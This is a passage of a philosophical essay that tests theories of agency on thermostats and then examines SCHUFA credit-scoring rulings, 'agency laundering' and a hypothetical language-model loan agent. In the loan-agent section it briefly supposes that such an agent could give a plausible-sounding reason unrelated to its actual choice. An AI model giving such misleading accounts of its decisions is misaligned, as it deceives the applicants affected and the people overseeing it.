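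*Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013) identifies two problems with finding norms in an organism's own workings. The first is to explain how failure can come in degrees and be reversed, since a bacterium that could fail only by dying could never do badly and recover. The second is to connect the processes that establish a norm with the behaviour that conforms to it. The paper models a minimal metabolism coupled to a mechanism for climbing a chemical gradient, so that norm-establishing and norm-following processes occur in one system.

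### How the thermostat does

The thermostat fails the individuality condition because its case, sensor and switch don't produce or repair one another, and they last without doing anything. A thermostat can spend ten years in a drawer and still work, whereas an *E. coli* cell at room temperature falls apart once its metabolism stops.

The candle that skewed the thermostat's reading is a better candidate for an individual. Its flame melts the wax, the melted wax climbs the wick, and the wax vapour feeds the flame. But the flame doesn't adjust its supply of wax or air, so it isn't an agent either.

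Barandiaran and colleagues don't require an agent to be alive. They allow that patterns of brain activity or social habits could form networks of the right kind, and some artefacts come close to qualifying. In many older gas heaters, a small pilot flame heats a metal junction, the junction generates a current, and the current holds open the valve that feeds the flame. If any of these processes stops, the others soon stop too. A thermostat connected to such a heater doesn't qualify as an agent, because turning the main burner on and off does nothing to keep the pilot flame alight.

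The thermostat comes closest to meeting the requirement of interactional asymmetry, partly because it is hard to say what makes something the source of an activity. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird supplies hardly any but still flies where it wants to go. Statistics about what influences what won't always help either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, except for a split second at the start.

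Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle on something weaker, which they call modulation. An agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other, as the diver does by jumping. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its surroundings, and p some of the conditions that govern how they interact. In simplified form,

dS/dt = F(S, E), dE/dt = G(S, E), and Δp = H(S).

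The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The equation for p breaks the symmetry because only the system's state appears in it, and it applies only some of the time.

The thermostat seems to satisfy these equations, because closing its switch changes whether the room warms or cools. It uses very little energy, as does the bird. However, Barandiaran and colleagues also require that the agent as a whole does the modulating. They say that a part which regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the rest of the system's state, acts on the system like an outside constraint. A thermostat is clearly such a part, so by this standard even a house with one doesn't regulate its own temperature.

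The thermostat also fails the normativity requirement. A room at 12 degrees is bad for the people in it, but makes no difference to the thermostat. Batteries that fail in the cold would change this, since heating the room would then also keep the thermostat running. But its thresholds would still be 19 and 21 degrees even if a new set of batteries needed 25. In the bacterium, by contrast, the metabolism that needs the food also influences the swimming.

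This is a possible answer to the point that people, too, got their first goals from elsewhere. The test on this account is whether the system itself is worse off when it fails, regardless of where the goal came from.

People often act against their own survival, which is a possible objection to this condition. A hunger striker is clearly an agent but isn't maintaining a metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that norms may also belong to psychological or cultural forms of life that sustain themselves, such as a political commitment. That seems right about the hunger striker, but it makes the condition much easier to meet, because almost any habit tends to keep itself going.

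### A rule that its own activity can change

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for a requirement that is easier to measure. They don't want to rely on behaviour alone, because it can hide what a system is capable of, as when the best poker player at the table loses with bad cards. They sort systems by how the output R depends on the input I:

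| Class | Rule | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | R(t) = α(t) × I(t) + noise | the system scales its input by a factor α that doesn't depend on the input |
| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] + noise | a fixed transformation T reshapes the input and may use memory |
| III | R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + noise, with T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R_t) | the transformation itself changes with the system's own past activity |

They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. They put the thermostat in Class I with simple reflexes, even if it adjusts its threshold.

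To show the differences, they simulated a thermostat and two versions of a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. One version also adjusts its own sensitivity.

| Simulated system | Output plotted against input | Delay | Strength of response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| thermostat | two fixed levels, no loop | none | constant |
| ordinary memristor | a loop that repeats exactly | small and constant | settles to a constant |
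| adapting memristor | a loop that drifts | grows over time | changes over time |

A loop means the same input can go with different outputs, which Kagan and colleagues take as a sign of memory. A drifting loop suggests that the rule is also changing.

These results reveal little about real thermostats. The simulated thermostat's switch flips on a regular schedule whatever the input, so it is more like a heater on a timer. A thermostat with a band would produce a loop, because at 20 degrees its heater may be either on or off. Such a thermostat doesn't fit Class I either, because Class I requires that one can work out the input from the output, apart from noise. Knowing that the heater is on isn't enough to recover a reading of 18.7. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although engineers generally use the two names for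 the same kind of control.

Their verdict holds despite these problems, because a thermostat with a fixed rule and one bit of memory still falls short of Class III. On this view, it lacks a rule that its own activity can change. This requirement is weaker than adaptation to changed effects, since the change needn't be an improvement. A thermostat that lowered both thresholds by a tenth of a degree each time it turned on the heater would belong to Class III, even though the house would slowly get colder.

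### Weighing how much a situation matters

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) is mainly about AI assistants that have to decide for themselves when to act, ask or keep quiet. Its theory requires five things of any agent, each at least in part: a lasting commitment, perception of the situation, an appraisal of how much it matters, a choice among permitted behaviours, and feedback that can change later behaviour.

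The thermostat has all of these in part except appraisal, which it lacks. Its feedback is only partial because it senses the effect of its switching but never changes its responses as a result.

Unlike Barandiaran and colleagues, Ferreira doesn't mind that the thermostat's goal comes from its owner. Setting the dial to 20 gives the device a mandate, a record of the revocable authority someone has given it to act on their behalf. But a mandate isn't enough to make something an agent, so Ferreira calls the thermostat a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent. The thermostat's inability to revise its mandate doesn't count against it, because Ferreira doesn't allow agents to extend their own authority either.

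Appraisal requires a system to evaluate its current input using something beyond that input, such as a memory, a model of the situation or the expected consequences of an action. The system must also weigh how much the situation matters, not just test a fixed condition. A thermostat that stores the number 20 and compares readings with it meets neither requirement. One with the rule "heat below 19 if anyone is home and frost is likely" would draw on more information, but would still test a fixed condition.

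Ferreira scores systems on nine elements that all forms of agency share, with a full point for an element that is fully present and half a point for one that is partly present. These scores are Ferreira's own judgements, not measurements:

| System | Score | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| thermostat | 22% | delegated system |
| chatbot without lasting memory | 33% | delegated system |
| chat assistant with memory and tools | 39% | delegated agent |
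| program that learns a game by playing itself | 50% | autonomous agent |
| coding agent | 56% | delegated agent |

The chat assistant scores only half a point higher than the chatbot. The extra half point is for appraisal, because what the assistant remembers affects what it brings up, and it weighs the consequences of an important action before taking it.

The distinction is just as fine for heating devices. The device that protects the pipes of an empty house should heat whenever the chance of a burst is above 0.1. An engineer could store that threshold in the device, or could have the device calculate the expected loss from heating and from not heating each evening and choose the smaller. The second design would weigh predicted consequences, which seems to meet both requirements for appraisal, and it would count as a delegated agent if it otherwise resembled a thermostat. The first design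 would not count as one, though both would make the same choice on every forecast.

This isn't absurd, because if the price of gas doubled, someone could enter the new price into the calculating device and it would work out a new threshold, whereas an engineer would have to redo the sum for the other device. But the advantage appears only when costs change. It seems odd that doing a multiplication could make a device an agent in a house where the costs stay the same.

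### Insects as typical agents

All of these accounts describe the thermostat by what it lacks. The philosopher Pacherie notes that philosophers have tended to model agency on intentional human action, which makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency.

Don Ross, a philosopher who works on economics, argues in *Why people are atypical agents* (2002) that the best examples of agents are simple systems that pursue goals and regulate themselves by feedback, such as insects. He thinks people, the usual model of an agent, are agents only "by extension", in the same sense as countries and corporations.

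Ross (2012), in *The Economic Agent*, gives a reason from economics, where an agent is whatever a utility function describes. This requires the agent's preferences to be consistent. It ranks any two options, if only as equal, and its preferences never form a circle, as they did for the person who kept paying to swap fruit. It also won't give something up to have x instead of y and later give up just as much to have y instead of x.

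People often fail to meet this standard. Their choices change with the wording of a question, and they change their minds as a tempting option gets closer. For example, someone may decide at bedtime to leave the heating off until eight to save money, then turn it up to 23 degrees at six. If an agent has one stable set of preferences, this person is easier to describe as two agents than as one. Ross points out that economists apply the term "agent" to households, countries and groups of neurons, and argues that a whole adult person shouldn't be the standard case.

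By this standard, a thermostat does very well, because its thresholds are the same at bedtime and at six and temptation can't change them. Ross's view also explains why calling such a simple device an agent can seem natural, which would be puzzling if the word properly applied only to people and other things merely resembled them faintly.

Choosing insects as the typical agents, however, doesn't settle whether feedback or self-maintenance matters. An insect regulates itself by feedback, but it also maintains its own body and dies if it fails, so it meets both Ross's conditions and those of Barandiaran and colleagues, whereas a thermostat has only feedback. Consistency is also too easy to achieve, since a thermostat jammed in the "off" position is consistent.

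Ross might not worry about the jammed thermostat. The economist's agent is a theoretical construction, and Ross says it is fair to ask scientists who use such a concept to justify it. Nobody would learn anything by treating the jammed thermostat as an agent. But then whether something is an agent depends partly on what someone is trying to explain.

### Four choices that come before the answer

Abel and colleagues generalize this dependence. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions but separate having a goal from adapting behaviour to pursue it, which gives four properties. They argue that deciding whether a system has each property requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. The four choices together make up a reference frame.

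**Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person uses it. Similarly, a thermostat could be just the box on the wall, or the box and the heater. The box takes in temperatures and sends out signals, while the box and heater together take in temperatures and give out heat. If we include the room as well, the temperature is no longer an input.

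Moving the boundary can also change what a system needs to remember. The thermostat doesn't need its one bit of memory if the heater's setting counts as an input. Abel and colleagues cite a similar result for programs that learn from rewards, where the best policy can depend on whether the boundary includes parts such as the random-number generator.

**Source of action.** When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we could say that falling over is something the wall does, but the source of the fall seems to be the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own movement. For the thermostat, the source depends on which causes we include. If we consider only the reading, the switch and the heater, the switch starts the heating. If we add the engineer's choice of rule, the switch looks more like an intermediate step. Similarly, in Kenton and colleagues' example,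 including a blueprint moved the decision from the thermometer to its designer.

Since any behaviour fits some goal, a frame needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Abel and colleagues remark that without one, a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. A thermostat has a goal if the principle counts any target a system returns to after a disturbance, but not if it counts only what a system needs to keep itself going.

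**Adaptivity.** The mathematician Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so it is useful to ask what a system adapts to. The thermostat adapts whenever it turns the heater on or off if adapting means any change of output in response to input, but it never adapts if adapting means changing the rule it follows.

Two frames can therefore share a boundary and still give opposite answers:

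| Choice | A frame that includes the thermostat | A frame that excludes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| boundary | the box and the heater | the box and the heater |
| source of action | whatever switches the heat on | whatever chose the rule |
| meaningful goal | a target it returns to after disturbances | something it needs to keep itself going |
| adaptation | a change of output | a change of rule |

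Much of the disagreement about thermostats has this form. Russell and Norvig's definition is close to the middle column's frame, while Barandiaran and colleagues' view of goals and Kenton and colleagues' view of adaptation belong in the right column.

### Relative or arbitrary

Abel and colleagues describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, but once the frame is fixed, the answer is not. Velocity works the same way. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and at 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and 35 would be wrong in either frame. Similarly, if only a change of rule counts as adapting, the claim that an ordinary thermostat adapts is false.

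Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depended on a frame of reference, it would be a property of someone's perspective rather than of the system, and so not objective. That seems too strong. A passenger's velocity relative to the ground depends on both the passenger and the ground, but it is still an objective fact, whether or not anyone adopts the ground as a frame.

The same point weakens the regress argument. An observer who picks out the box on the wall is choosing one of many possible boundaries, and what follows from that choice doesn't depend on who made it. We would need to ask who drew the observer's own boundary if boundaries existed only once an observer had drawn them.

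Agency still differs from velocity in important ways. Anyone who knows the speed of the train can convert one figure into the other by adding or subtracting 30. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency, and they leave even a precise definition of a frame to later work. A frame for agency also includes a view about which goals are meaningful, while a frame in physics includes no view about which speeds count as fast. Someone who wants to exclude thermostats can therefore choose a frame that excludes them, and then appear to have discovered that they aren't agents.

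Some facts about motion don't depend on the frame. Observers who move steadily relative to one another disagree about how fast a train is going, but they agree on whether it is braking. A similar fact about agency would have to hold in every reasonable frame. The jammed thermostat doesn't adapt in either of the frames in the table, because neither its output nor its rule ever changes. But Abel and colleagues cite a result that any policy is adaptive under some definition of a meaningful change and non-adaptive under another, so someone must first say which frames are reasonable. In physics, steadily moving frames are special because the laws of motion take the same form in all of them. Nobody has found a comparable reason for preferring certain frames for agency.

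There are more modest reasons to prefer one frame to another. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could lead to a principle for choosing frames by how well they help to predict or explain a system. Such a principle would favour a boundary around the box and the heater over one around the box and half the sofa, because the sofa doesn't help to predict the heating.

Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions can also be used to choose a boundary. A line around a bacterium's membrane is better than one that includes some of the pond, because the processes inside the membrane keep one another going, while the pond water would be there without them. Any observer can check this. But the conditions don't always pick out a single boundary. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that self-sustaining networks can overlap or contain one another, so a cell, an immune system and a whole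 person may each have such a boundary. The conditions also don't help much with the thermostat, which has no self-sustaining network.

For artefacts, where to draw the boundary may have to depend on the purpose of the question. Someone who wants to know why the house is cold needs a boundary between the thermostat and the heater, since either could be broken. An insurer who wants to know who is responsible for burst pipes has to include the people who chose the threshold. Different purposes justify different boundaries, but a comparison has to draw them in the same way throughout. If a bacterium counts as adaptive because its swimming changes with the concentration of food, then a thermostat must count as adaptive because its switching changes with the temperature, and anyone who wants to exclude it needs a different reason.

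## When one program acts on another program's score

Where to draw the boundary becomes a practical question when two programs owned by different companies together produce a refusal. In July 2018 a woman in Germany applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit bureau, sent the bank a score of 85.96%, and the bank turned her down, although SCHUFA had no record of her failing to pay anyone. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* (2025), TeamBank took the score to mean "significantly increased to high risk".

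In the simplest case, one program takes in personal data and returns a score of 0.8596. Another compares this score with a threshold, say 0.889, and sends a refusal because the score is lower. TeamBank's process was more complicated, since it also used information such as income and existing debts, but the argument from interpretation is about cases like the simple one.

### From 85.96% to a refusal

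Several people and things have to contribute before such a number can lead to a refusal:

| Question | What answers it |
| --- | --- |
| What does the number estimate? | SCHUFA's choice to predict repayment |
| Why is it 85.96 for this person? | how people with similar characteristics behaved in the past |
| Is 85.96 good or bad? | the bank's experience with its own borrowers |
| Where is the threshold? | the bank's view of its possible gains and losses |
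| What happens below it? | the bank's rule that the program should refuse |

SCHUFA groups each person with others who have comparable characteristics and assumes they will behave alike. The score therefore mainly describes the group. It means roughly that 8,600 out of 10,000 people with records like hers would repay such a loan.

Most people with a score of 85.96% would repay, so it isn't obviously a bad score. TeamBank had its own scorecard for this type of loan, which attracts riskier borrowers than ordinary bank loans. The scorecard used the bank's past losses, and its predictions were harsher than those of SCHUFA's standard score for banks.

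The threshold depends on costs, as it did for the frozen pipes. Suppose the bank earns 500 euros when a customer repays a loan and loses 3,000 when the customer defaults. It breaks even when the probability of repayment is 3,000/3,500, or 85.7%, so it should lend to her. If a default loses 4,000 euros instead, the break-even point is 88.9%, and it should refuse. The second program contains only the resulting threshold, not the reasons for it.

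That program adds very little interpretation. Its rule, "refuse below 0.889", would work the same way if the numbers were humidity readings. If SCHUFA began to report the probability of default instead of repayment, the woman's score would become 14.04%. The program would still refuse her, along with nearly everyone else, and would lend only to people with at least an 88.9% chance of default.

A programmer could also move the comparison into the first program, which would then return the word "refuse" for the second program to pass on. Every applicant would get the same answer as before. If reading the score made the second program an agent, moving this one line of code would stop it from being one. A defender of the argument could reply that the first program is now the agent. But then an algorithm can interpret its own output, and step 1, which says that algorithms only return outputs,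 no longer separates the algorithm from its interpreter.

### A thermostat that only displays its answer

Perhaps the second program seems like an agent because it does something with the number. A thought experiment from an online forum tests this idea with a website where people type in the state of their thermostat to see whether the heater should be on. If someone enters 18.7 degrees, the site displays "on". The site performs the same computation as the thermostat, but it no longer looks like an agent.

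The person who proposed this compared thermostats with online maps. Mapping software searches for the best route and can plan around obstacles, yet we usually think of it as a tool. A thermostat does far less, but it is more closely connected to the world because it measures a room's temperature and controls a heater.

Two systems can therefore perform the same computation and differ in how much they look like agents. Unlike the thermostat, the website takes input that may be an hour old or invented, and its output doesn't control a heater. It gets no feedback unless the visitor comes back with a new reading.

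Restoring the connections makes the device look like an agent again, but that doesn't prove they are enough for real agency. A mousetrap is also affected by the world and has effects on it. The connections explain how an output has effects, but leave open whether those effects are the device's actions.

A person can also connect an output to an action. Suppose a homeowner checks the website every minute and always follows the instructions it displays. The room will warm and cool just as it would with an ordinary thermostat. But the homeowner might sometimes ignore the site, so how firmly an output is connected to an action depends on how reliably the person acts on it.

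SCHUFA in effect argued that it resembled the website. It said it only sent information to its business partners, who made the decisions about contracts.

### When producing a score is already a decision

The woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the central question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

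EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment, the judges considered three conditions for this right to apply:

- *There must be a decision.* The law doesn't define the word, and the judges thought it broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
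- *It must rest solely on automated processing.* SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, so it met this condition.
- *It must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.* The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract. Such scoring is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person being scored, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

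The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would have made no decision to explain, and the bank would owe an explanation it couldn't give, because a lender generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score.

The same calculation can be a decision when SCHUFA sends the result to a bank that nearly always follows it, but not when the bank hardly looks at it. The title of Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) is a neat summary but omits this condition. The condition makes sense if the purpose is to protect the applicant, who is affected only in the first case. The judgment places duties on the company and doesn't imply that SCHUFA's software is an agent. Even Hill, who thinks that programs never decide anything, could accept it.

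An Austrian case comes closest to the simple chain of two programs. A customer applied online for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the Austrian data protection authority found in September 2025 that no human had taken part in the rejection. A score from the credit bureau KSV1870 had been decisive.

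The authority held that both companies had made automated decisions. It accepted that the supplier's decision was necessary for entering into a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for telling customers too little. That justification did not apply to KSV1870, which may no longer calculate this customer's score for automated decisions without consent. In law, a single refusal can therefore involve two decisions, one by each company.

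### How firmly the score must be connected to the refusal

German courts have since disagreed about how to establish that a lender draws strongly on a score, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes. In 2024 the regional court in Leipzig considered an abstract risk of such influence enough. Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg required specific proof that the score had determined the decision in question. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) takes a middle position by presuming that a business that pays for scores relies on them, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

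The woman's case ended in Wiesbaden in November 2025. PPC Land reports that the court found TeamBank's reliance on the score sufficient, even if other factors also affected the outcome. SCHUFA has to list the factors in order of influence and explain how changes in her data would alter the score. It also has to explain why 85.96% counted as "significantly increased to high risk", but it doesn't have to reveal its formulas.

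A score that stays inside the bureau's computer is an easier case. According to the headnote of Gesetze Bayern's *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025), calculating a score has no legal or similar effect on a person if nobody else learns the result.

In 2026 the highest courts in Austria and Germany both required more than a possible connection between a score and a decision. Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. It overturned the lower court's ruling because the lower court had established only that a bad score *could* lead to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments or invoice, not that anyone had refused him anything.

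Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four SCHUFA cases on 21 October. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), it overturned judgments in favour of the claimants because the court in Dresden hadn't checked whether the scores had influenced anyone's decision about a contract. But it also made that influence much easier to prove. If SCHUFA sends a company a score and a refusal soon follows, courts will presume that the score was decisive. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule.

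Timing is fairly weak evidence of a cause. A bank might receive a mediocre score and, a second later, refuse the loan because the applicant earns too little. A better test, like the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, would be to run the application again with a higher score and see whether the bank still refused. The bank could easily do this but the applicant can't, which is a good reason to start with a presumption in the applicant's favour.

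Privacy campaigners still dislike the German ruling. In Berliner Morgenpost's *Schufa*, Martin Baumann, a lawyer at noyb, objects that people must show a significant disadvantage before they can enforce their right to an explanation. Someone who wants to check their score for mistakes before applying for a flat therefore has to wait until a mistake has harmed them.

### Crediting the act to an algorithm

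According to *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, banks for years referred people with bad scores to SCHUFA, which replied that the decision was the bank's.

In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) call something very close to this "agency laundering". Someone launders agency when they obscure their part in a questionable act by attributing the act to a process that looks neutral, much as a money launderer mixes dubious cash with money that looks respectable.

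In their main example, which involves no computer, a business owner wants to replace her older, better-paid employees with contractors. She hires a consultant who she knows will recommend this, and cites the report when the employees complain. She could have dismissed them without it, but by hiring the consultant she implies that someone disinterested weighed the evidence and could have reached a different conclusion.

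In general, a person or organisation launders its agency with respect to some act if

1. it has the authority to perform the act, both officially and in practice;
2. it gives some process, person or other entity practical authority over the act;
3. it credits the conclusions of that process with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability; and
4. it thereby obscures its own authority.

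A bank that tells a rejected applicant "the score wasn't good enough" may meet all four conditions. It was free to lend, it let the score determine the outcome, it treats the score as objective, and the applicant leaves thinking that the bank didn't make the decision. SCHUFA fits the definition less well when it says the bank is responsible, because SCHUFA never had the authority to grant the loan. But it does have authority over how it calculates scores, and it plays down their effect.

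An intermediary doesn't have to be an agent for someone to hide a decision behind it. A landlord could lock a thermostat at 17 degrees and tell shivering tenants that "the system" has found the most efficient temperature. The consultant is an agent, yet the owner still hides her own decision behind the consultant's report. So people can hide behind a program whether or not it is an agent, and proving that it is one wouldn't clear them of responsibility.

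Rubel and colleagues apply their definition to two American legal disputes. In one, the Houston school district used a program called EVAAS to judge teachers by their students' test results, and repeatedly stressed how rigorous and reliable it was. Rubel and colleagues object that the program might measure students' progress accurately without measuring how far each teacher was responsible for it. By praising the measurement, the district drew attention away from its own choice to dismiss people based on the results.

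The other dispute concerned Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing his risk scores from COMPAS. The state's supreme court let the sentence stand because the judge had given independent reasons for it. It also ruled that courts may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that reports containing them must warn of their limitations. Rubel and colleagues think these limits make laundering harder. Loomis's case, like that of the woman in Germany, depended largely on whether the score had determined the outcome.

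### Whether people blame algorithms less

Laundering works only if other people accept the story. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues tested this in eight studies, reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In most of them, participants read about a company that hired almost no women for technical jobs because its initial screening favoured men. Some read that a human resources specialist had rated the applications, and others read that an algorithm had.

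The table shows average ratings from four of the studies. The last column shows the gap in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Participants | Rating | Algorithm | Human | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 230 Americans | prejudiced motive (0–100) | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| 770 Americans | outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |
| 155 Norwegian technology workers | outrage at the discrimination (1–7) | 6.2 | 6.6 | 0.34 |
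| 458 Americans | outrage at the company (0–100) | 65 | 60 | not significant |

People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, although they were still outraged. In the second study, Bigman and colleagues found no significant difference in outrage among the first 240 participants, so they recruited more. This would be a reason for caution if they hadn't found the same pattern in five further studies, which included discrimination by race and age. One of these used a roughly representative British sample of 1,503 people and found a smaller gap of 0.26.

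Among the Norwegian workers, the gap was larger for those who said they knew more about AI, so ignorance about technology doesn't seem to be the cause.

The results for outrage at the company are less clear. Before hearing about any discrimination, participants were more outraged at a company that screened applicants by algorithm than at one that used a person (24 points against 11). Learning of the discrimination raised their outrage less if an algorithm was responsible (41 points against 49), but not by enough less to leave that company better off. In another study, though, participants who directly compared two such companies judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly.

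Bigman and colleagues argue that the gap exists because people are outraged by prejudiced motives and attribute them less to algorithms than to humans. To test this, they told some participants that the company behind the algorithm was known for treating women badly. Outrage then averaged 5.8 on the seven-point scale, about the same as for a human culprit. It averaged 5.5 when participants knew nothing about the programmers and 5.0 when the company was known for treating women well. People seem to think that a program can take on its makers' motives, much as Searle thought it could get its meaning from them.

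Another experiment complicates this explanation. Describing the algorithm as humanlike, with tastes and opinions of its own, raised the average rating for prejudice from 46 to 60 out of 100, but outrage stayed at 52. Something else about the humanlike description must have lowered outrage.

More recent evidence suggests that organisations can't count on being excused. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. This is consistent with the other results, because people can be less angry about an act and still hold the organisation fully responsible for it. But participants assigned more responsibility to bodies that had developed the algorithm themselves than to those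 that had got it from outside. An organisation that wants to avoid blame may therefore gain more from outsourcing than from automation.

### A reader that works out what to do

So far, the second program has only compared two numbers. Suppose the bank replaces it with a language-model agent, which is a language model that can use other programs and choose its next step. The bank gives the agent the score of 85.96%, the name of the scorecard and the woman's file, and instructs it to approve loans that customers are likely to repay.

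Such an agent might look up the scorecard and find that its predictions are harsher than the standard ones. It might see in her file that she has kept up with a mortgage, and ask for her payslips before answering. If SCHUFA switched to reporting the probability of default, the agent could read the new label and infer that a low number now meant low risk, whereas the fixed comparison doesn't use the label. The agent could also miss the label, or give a sensible-sounding reason that had little to do with its choice.

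The agent clearly interprets the score in the sense that requires only a response. It also much more plausibly represents something beyond its input than the fixed comparison does, for the same reason as the climate controller that could recognise Grandpa. The score, the mortgage and the payslips all bear on a single conclusion, that she will probably repay.

The agent also behaves as if it judges, since it works out what the score means for a purpose and can revise its conclusion, as the nurse did with the thermometer. Whether this is real judgement depends on whether judging requires understanding. Searle would deny that the agent understands, for the same reasons as in the Chinese room.

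In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), Van Lier argues that the user supplies the understanding, and that a language model produces meaningful text only together with someone who writes the prompt and checks the result. The two form a "collaborative agent", of which the model is a dependent part. For Van Lier, a system is an agent in the full sense only if some things are up to it. Van Lier criticises the philosopher Luciano Floridi for a broader definition that also covers earthquakes.

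This is quite a good description of a loan officer who consults a model and corrects its draft. It is less convincing when another program supplies the prompt and no employee sees the answer before the customer does. Van Lier discusses a similar case, laboratories in which an AI system designs experiments and a robot carries them out. One can call these laboratories autonomous because they work independently, or highly automated because people have fixed the equipment and much of the method. The same is true of the loan agent, which chooses what to look up but works with a goal and tools that the bank chose.

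Under some recent definitions, the machine that interprets the score would be an agent. It has the "policy generator" that *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires, and the fixed comparison doesn't. By Ferreira's (2026) standards, it would probably be a delegated agent, since it seems capable of appraisal.

The sociological objection is that a program can't have agency by itself. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to one another when they work out who is responsible for what in a particular setting. They cite an experiment in which some people saw a chatbot as an agent and others didn't. They also point to languages such as Samoan, whose grammar can mark the person who throws a rock differently from the person who falls over, which lets researchers observe whom speakers treat as an agent.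 In their view, it makes no sense to say that AI models have "increasing agency". Such talk is also convenient for companies, because it can shift blame from developers to an opaque network.

Timaite and Castelle's evidence shows that attributions of agency vary, but not that nothing in the systems could make those attributions right or wrong. A program that can correct for a reversed scale differs from one that can't, regardless of who observes them. Timaite and Castelle could accept this and still refuse to call the difference "agency". Their warning about blame is sound either way. A bank may even find it easier to deflect blame with a language model than with a bare score, because the model can write the applicant a thoughtful letter that presents the refusal as unavoidable.

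The bank could answer that the language model will only advise and that an employee will make every decision. Like the thermostat website, the model would then interpret the score as well as before, in whatever sense it does, but would no longer refuse anyone a loan. The fixed comparison refuses people loans while interpreting almost nothing. Interpreting a score and acting on it are therefore separate abilities.

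In practice, the separation between the recommendation and the decision depends on the employee. An employee who reads the file and often disagrees with the model is making the decision. If the employee accepts 99 recommendations out of 100 without opening the file, the bank is drawing strongly on the model's output, and by the CJEU's reasoning the recommendation could itself be the decision.
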